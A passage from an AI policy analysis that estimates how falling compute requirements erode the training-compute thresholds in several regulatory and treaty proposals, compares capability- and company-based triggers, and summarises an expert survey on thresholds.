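Scher and colleagues use an estimate from earlier work by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold each year.

Aguirre proposed the cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, 21 months before December 2026. At a sixfold yearly gain:

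compute needed in December 2026 = 10^27 ÷ 6^(21/12) ≈ 10^27 ÷ 23 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could therefore now use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a run at the cap using March 2025 methods. At a threefold gain, it would need about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is far below both Aguirre's and ControlAI's caps. It is below California's threshold of 10^26, so the state's law for frontier developers wouldn't apply to a company that trained nothing larger. Under Aguirre's liability rules, the developer could claim the safe harbour for small systems, which may extend to 10^26 FLOP. It would then avoid strict liability by supplying a credible estimate of its compute, without a safety case, even though the model is as capable as one that Aguirre originally placed at the edge of prohibition. This is probably the most serious effect of the change, because Aguirre intended liability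 to restrain companies until regulation was ready.

The duties that start at 10^25 FLOP still apply, including ControlAI's training licence, Aguirre's registration and the EU's rules for systemic risk. The bans in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, MIRI's agreement and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues also still apply. The next table shows roughly when the compute needed for the same ability would fall below each threshold.

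| Threshold | Duties that would no longer apply | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law; strict liability under Aguirre's plan | Mid-2026 | Spring 2027 |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI's licence; Aguirre's registration; EU systemic-risk rules; Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban; Miotti and Wasil's ban | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
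| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's approval | Summer 2031 | 2035 |

The later dates are very uncertain because nobody knows whether progress will continue at the same rate. MIRI's proposal would also restrict research to slow progress, so the last two rows show what might happen if those restrictions failed.

To keep Aguirre's cap at a constant level of ability, the agency would have to lower it by about 14% a month. If it reviewed the cap only once a year, the cap would be six times too high just before each review. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. MIRI's 30-day emergency power would be useful after a jump like that if both governments then agreed to make the change permanent.

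A drafter could reverse the default and have the caps fall on a schedule unless the authority voted to stop them. I think this would be safer than a fixed cap, but if the drafter overestimated progress, the treaty would ban harmless models. Companies would also resist each reduction much harder than a cap set above anything they had yet built, because it would take away something they had already bought chips to do.

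Aguirre warns that the caps may need to become tighter or may lose their relevance as algorithms improve, in which case governments would need rules based on capability or risk.

### Reasoning at run time

Training compute thresholds also don't account for what a model gains from computation while it answers. Developers can improve a reasoning model's results by giving it more time, tools or copies of itself, without changing the training total.

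Suppose that long reasoning improves a model as much as ten times more training compute would. A developer could then match the model in the last calculation with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The run would no longer need ControlAI's training licence or Aguirre's registration, but it would still break the 10^24 FLOP bans in MIRI's agreement and in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. The factor of ten is invented, and the sixfold estimate may already include some of the benefit from reasoning, but a factor of about four would be enough to bring the run down to the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

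Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP applies to all the computation that goes into an output, including the run-time computation that produces it. In practice, run-time computation adds almost nothing to the total. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 40 million of a 4 × 10^25 FLOP training run.

The separate speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is more relevant, but it is high. It would let the same model produce up to 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies to work together as one system at 100 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people can read. A government worried about large teams of AI agents would need a much lower limit.

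MIRI's proposal has no equivalent cap. Its technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable, and could respond by lowering the training thresholds, but this wouldn't affect existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running models would have to be more invasive, and give this as a reason to stop training before anyone builds a dangerous model.

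### Triggers based on capability or on the company

A capability trigger doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. If the model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, it belongs in RT-3 regardless of its compute, and its developer needs an approved plan. Miotti and Wasil's treaty lets states add their own rules based on a model's benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities or field of use.

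Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, which led MIRI to choose compute as its trigger. A capability trigger therefore works better for deciding whether a developer may release a model than whether it may train one. It also gives a developer a reason to make its model look weak in tests, whereas compute leaves traces in electricity bills and chip records.

The Carnegie Endowment paper argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. Modern AI products combine several models with other software, so their risks don't come from any one model, and rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. If the rules apply to companies whose total spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold, a company can't avoid them by splitting a product into smaller models or by shifting computation from training to run time. This approach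 works well for security, whistleblower protection and internal risk management, because these are already duties of an organisation.

Company-based rules fail when a small company can afford to train a dangerous model. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs around $1 billion, which only very large companies could afford. The equivalent run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $40 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford while earning far less than the $500 million in revenue that triggers California's heavier duties. An international agreement would also have to cover government and military laboratories, which may have no revenue and don't publish their budgets.

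Compute is still useful for finding such a start-up. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require it to register before training, and an authority could then use tests to decide what else it had to do. This would work until the compute needed for training fell below that threshold too, possibly within a year.

### What experts think of compute thresholds

In September and October 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

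They were most divided over the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute, but they mostly agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. This agreement counts against schemes that ban every model above a compute threshold, and much less against using compute to decide which models need a closer look.

On average, participants from private companies were slightly against that second use (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Only about 25 of those who stated their sector worked in private companies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is unsurprising that these participants were less supportive, since their employers would bear the cost.

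A parallel public consultation had 45 participants. Of these, 25 described compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said compute thresholds can quickly become outdated. Only four strongly opposed using compute thresholds, and 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds.

The experts agreed much more about who should decide. They firmly rejected thresholds set only by AI companies (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). MIRI's council of two governments would meet their demand for verification better than their preference for shared control.

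The survey is less helpful on how many tiers a scheme should have. Participants leaned against a single compute threshold (−0.53). But asked whether there should be at least two, 14% answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement, and about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed.
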